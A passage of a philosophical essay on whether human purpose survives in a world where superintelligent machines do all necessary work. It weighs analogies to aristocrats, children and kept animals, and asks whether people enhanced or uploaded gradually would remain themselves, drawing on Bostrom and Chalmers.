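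Aristocrats come closer to life in a solved world, where human effort is no longer needed, because many of them never had to earn a living. Bostrom observes that people in this position sometimes lead great lives. But aristocrats commanded armies, governed provinces and managed estates, and nobody thought their servants could do all of this better. They also had a rank to defend. People would probably still compete in a solved world, since two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can't both have it, however rich the world becomes. But neither could get ahead by working harder.

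In Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that machines will surpass all human skills and that "we might all be like children again". When he was a boy, he and his friends invented a new game almost every day. He says machines could help people invent games, but people would still have to play them. Children show that someone can be happy and absorbed while others do everything necessary. But children's play also prepares them for adult life, when they expect to take charge, and adults in a solved world would have no such future to prepare for.

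Samuel Butler compared people living under superior machines to horses and dogs kept by people. A well-kept dog seems content and isn't troubled by its owner's greater intelligence. But people would know what they were missing, so a dog's contentment is little guide to theirs. The comparison is also too gloomy in one way, because a person, unlike a dog, can ask for an explanation or object to a decision. It is more useful as a warning about dependence. When engines replaced horses on farms and roads, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

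### Would the enhanced thinkers still be us?

Integration would mean becoming superintelligent ourselves, by enhancing our brains or moving our minds onto computers. Chalmers thought it the most promising of the four options. It would preserve human purpose only if the resulting thinkers were still the people who began the process, or at least their recognisable successors.

Chalmers considered a gradual version, in which surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. He surely survives the first operation, and it is hard to name a later one that would end his existence, so after 100 months the fully electronic person seems to be the same man. But if a machine instead scans his brain without harming it and runs the copy on a computer, the man is still on the scanning table and has no reason to think he has moved into the computer.

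The argument for gradual replacement isn't conclusive, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing every grain does. Still, people's bodies replace much of their material over a lifetime, and nobody thinks this kills them.

The circuits in Chalmers's example only preserve what the man could already do. To become superintelligent, he would have to add new abilities. If these made him 10% more capable each month, he would be nearly 14,000 times as capable after 100 months, and his original abilities would make up less than 0.01% of the total. One could compare him to a child who has grown up, or see him as a machine with a very small human part.

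A child also becomes someone she could not have imagined, but her memories and attachments help to shape the adult. The enhanced man would have a similar claim to be the same person if his own concerns guided each addition. His approval afterwards would prove little, because a mind given new wishes would naturally approve of them. Bostrom allows that people who upgraded themselves for long enough might become hard to distinguish from purely artificial minds.

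Even if enhanced people remained themselves, integration would only end their inferiority to the machines. An enhanced mathematician could follow any proof the machines produced, but if they had already proved everything she cared about, she would, like William Seeker, have to decide whether to look up the answers.
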